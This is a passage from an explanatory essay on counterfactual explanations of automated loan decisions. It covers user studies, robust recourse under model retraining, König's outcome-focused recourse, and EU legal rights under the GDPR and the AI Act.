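Counterfactuals were slightly quicker when the timetable suited the advice, but when it didn't, most people followed them anyway and the student waited longer. People with reason codes found the faster plan more often, because they could see from the list which other skills would count. Still, 74% of participants said they preferred counterfactuals, often because they gave exact numbers.

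Upadhyay and colleagues then tried to improve both explanations. Replacing the list with bars showing how much each skill mattered did not significantly raise the success rate and made plans slightly slower on the awkward timetables, although 76% of people preferred the bars. Giving people two counterfactuals led to more successful applications than reason codes did, but plans were still slower when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Offering several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, therefore solves only part of the problem.

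The reason codes had an advantage that a real bank's might not have, because the model was linear and the researchers ranked the skills by its weights, which made the list correct for every applicant. In effect, they compared a local counterfactual with a short global explanation. For the loan model, such a list would put savings above income, whereas a ranking by each feature's contribution to Ada's score would wrongly steer her towards income. A complicated model may have no single ranking that is correct for everyone.

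The participants were also advising imaginary students, for a bonus of at most ten cents per student. Someone who had to take the courses herself might question the advice more.

In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanation, one saw an importance score for each feature, one saw ordinary counterfactuals, and one saw interval counterfactuals, which give a range for each feature instead of a single value. For Ada, an interval counterfactual might be "with an income between 50 and 58 and savings between 5 and 9, you would have been approved."

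The experiment had three parts:

- With the AI's prediction and the explanation in front of them, people who saw intervals estimated the true price significantly better than people who saw no explanation. Ordinary counterfactuals fell just short of a significant improvement (p = 0.079).
- With only the details of the house, no group was significantly better than the others at estimating the price or at guessing what the AI would predict.
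- When people had to choose between the AI's prediction and their own, those who had seen intervals chose the AI significantly more often than those without explanations. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the kinds of explanation, so their data don't establish their conclusion that intervals are clearly superior. They also treat the better price estimates as a sign that people understood the model, but then the same people should have been better at guessing its predictions, and they weren't. It seems at least as likely that intervals made them rely more on the prediction they could see.

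Relying on the AI was mostly sensible in this experiment, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. With a model that was often wrong, the same explanations could have made their decisions worse.

### Do people learn more from explanations of many cases?

The idea of testing explanations for groups of similar cases came from dairy farmers. In focus groups about a model that predicts disease in cows, farmers said they often saw the same prediction for several similar animals. A single counterfactual blood-cell count for five such animals might reveal a pattern that five separate counterfactuals, each with a different count, would hide.

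In *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023) tested this with 207 people and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They published a later version as *Explaining Multiple Instances Counterfactually* (Warren, Delaney and colleagues, 2024). As in the drink-driving experiment, people made 40 predictions with feedback and explanations, then 40 without.

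One group of participants saw ordinary counterfactuals, which could give each person a different target, such as working 50 hours a week for Tom, 62 for Mary and 45 for Joe. The others saw group counterfactuals, which gave all five people in a set the same target, such as 50 hours. Some of these participants also read a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. The table shows the results in the 2023 version.

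| Explanations | Correct without feedback | Gain since the first half | Satisfaction (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single counterfactuals | 81.6% | 1.9 points | 26.6 |
| Group counterfactuals | 83.9% | 4.9 points | 25.8 |
| Group counterfactuals with a hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points | 28.5 |

Warren and colleagues describe the improvement in understanding as "modest but definite", which seems generous, because the usual test found no significant difference between the three conditions in accuracy, satisfaction, trust or confidence. They base their claim on a test for a steady rise from single counterfactuals to group counterfactuals to group counterfactuals with a hint, but accuracy was highest in the middle condition. People were already right about 80% of the time in the first half, which left little room for any explanation to help. Since everyone saw some kind of counterfactual, the experiment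 can't show how much of the gain came from practice alone.

A group counterfactual is also only a small step towards a global explanation, since each one covered five people. Ley and colleagues tested explanations of whole models by asking 24 people with a background in AI to look for recourse bias in two models, using the output of either GLOBE-CE or AReS. They removed people who had misunderstood the basic concepts, evened up the groups, and analysed eight answers for each method.

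| Model | AReS: saw a bias | AReS: described it correctly | GLOBE-CE: saw a bias | GLOBE-CE: described it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased against women, but with harder recourse for men | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Harder recourse for foreign workers | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the first model, AReS and GLOBE-CE would have looked equally good if people had been asked only whether they saw a bias. Only the GLOBE-CE group knew how many people each rule applied to, so AReS's rules might have worked much better with those numbers. For the second model, GLOBE-CE found changes close to the smallest possible ones, so people could compare how much each group really needed to change. With eight people per method, though, a difference of four correct answers to none could still be due to chance.

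This study compared two global methods and had no group that looked for the bias with local counterfactuals, so it can't show that global explanations are better for finding it. The group-counterfactual experiment compared explanations of single cases with explanations of five cases. The internship experiment compared a local explanation with a global one, but the global one was a feature ranking, not a counterfactual. None of these experiments tests whether a global counterfactual explanation teaches people more about a model than a series of local ones.

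### What if the model changes before Ada reapplies?

In the internship experiment, the same model refused the first application and judged the second. But a bank may well retrain its model while Ada is still saving. If the new model requires 62 points instead of 60, an income of 50 and savings of 5 are no longer enough, even though she has done everything the bank told her to do.

Her own circumstances can also change, and the nearest counterfactual leaves her no margin for this. If her income rises to 50 but her savings fall from 5 to 4, her score is only 58.

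Robust methods look for a change that would work under every model in a chosen range. Suppose the bank expects that after retraining, each thousand in savings will add between 1.8 and 2.2 points, and the threshold will be between 58 and 62. A robust search finds a change that works for the worst combination, which for Ada is 1.8 points per thousand and a threshold of 62.

| What Ada does | Increase needed under today's model | Increase needed under every model in the range |
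|---|---|---|
| Earn more | 10 | 13 |
| Save more | 5 | 7.2 |

To get the guarantee, Ada needs 30% more effort if she raises her income and 44% more if she raises her savings. Saving becomes relatively less attractive because the value of savings might change. If she could raise her income to at most 52 and couldn't save any more, she would have recourse under today's model but no robust recourse.

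The guarantee also holds only within the range. If the bank raised the threshold to 65 and left the rest of the model unchanged, an income of 53 and savings of 5 would give her 63 points, and the model would refuse her again. A wider range would protect her against this, but it would require even more of her, and she would have wasted the extra effort if the model never changed.

Ada's own circumstances may also change, and an explanation can allow for this by giving a range of values. Methods that do this produce interval counterfactuals like those Röber and colleagues tested. An Explanation Card would state how much her other features could change. Neither obliges the bank to keep the same model.

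The bank could instead promise to approve anyone who follows its advice within, say, a year. Ada would then need only the 10 in extra income, and the bank would bear the risk that its new model would reject her. This seems fairer than asking applicants to protect themselves against the bank's decisions, but the bank would sometimes have to make loans that its latest model would reject.

### Getting approved or becoming able to repay

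Suppose Ada borrows 5 from her brother and puts it in her savings account. The loan model now gives her 60 points and approves her. She is no more likely to repay the bank than before, and perhaps less likely, since she now has two debts. If she had found a better-paid job instead, she would also have been approved, and she would have been more able to repay.

A search for the nearest counterfactual treats these two routes alike because it considers only the model's output. Gunnar König and colleagues proposed in 2023 that recourse should aim to improve the real outcome that the model predicts, not just to gain acceptance. If a person's true chance of repaying rises, an accurate model should usually approve her.

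Finding such advice requires more causal knowledge than ordinary causal recourse does, because the bank also needs to know how Ada's features affect repayment. The loan model gives her the same points for a deposit regardless of why savings predict repayment. But the deposit won't make her any more likely to repay if savings only reflect careful habits, whereas it might if they protect her against a bad month.

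The advice may also be harder to carry out. Improving her finances could take years, whereas moving money between accounts takes a day. Someone who needs a loan quickly, and has good reason to think that the model underestimates her, may reasonably just want to be accepted. The bank has the opposite interest, and lenders worry that detailed explanations help people to game their models. But approval without improvement can also hurt the applicant if she ends up with a debt she can't repay.

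The difference also affects how long advice stays valid. If thousands of refused applicants borrow money to raise their balances, a high balance will no longer predict repayment. A retrained model would then give balances less weight and could refuse the people who followed the advice. In later work, König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only features that cause the outcome. If a higher income helps people repay, it should still predict repayment after many applicants have raised their incomes.

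### What the law asks for

If Ada lives in the European Union, she may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances inadequate. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would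 be enough.

The Court also said that an explanation might be sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it tells the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and a company could reasonably start with one. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

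But a single local counterfactual would probably not be enough. If the bank told Ada only that "with an income of 50, you would have been approved", she would not learn that the model also used her savings, or that savings count double. She could not check whether the bank had recorded her savings correctly, although one purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision. The Court's phrase "the extent to which" also suggests that one counterfactual is too few. The bank would come closer to meeting the duty if it listed the data it had used, explained roughly how each item counted, and gave a few counterfactuals that changed different features.

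Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation to explain the role of an AI system in its decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This applies to decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A counterfactual might convey one of the main elements, but Ada couldn't learn from it whether a bank employee reviewed her application or whether the model's output determined the outcome.

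It is less clear when Ada could use this right. The Act was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so a bank could argue that she has to wait. Her right under the GDPR doesn't depend on either date.
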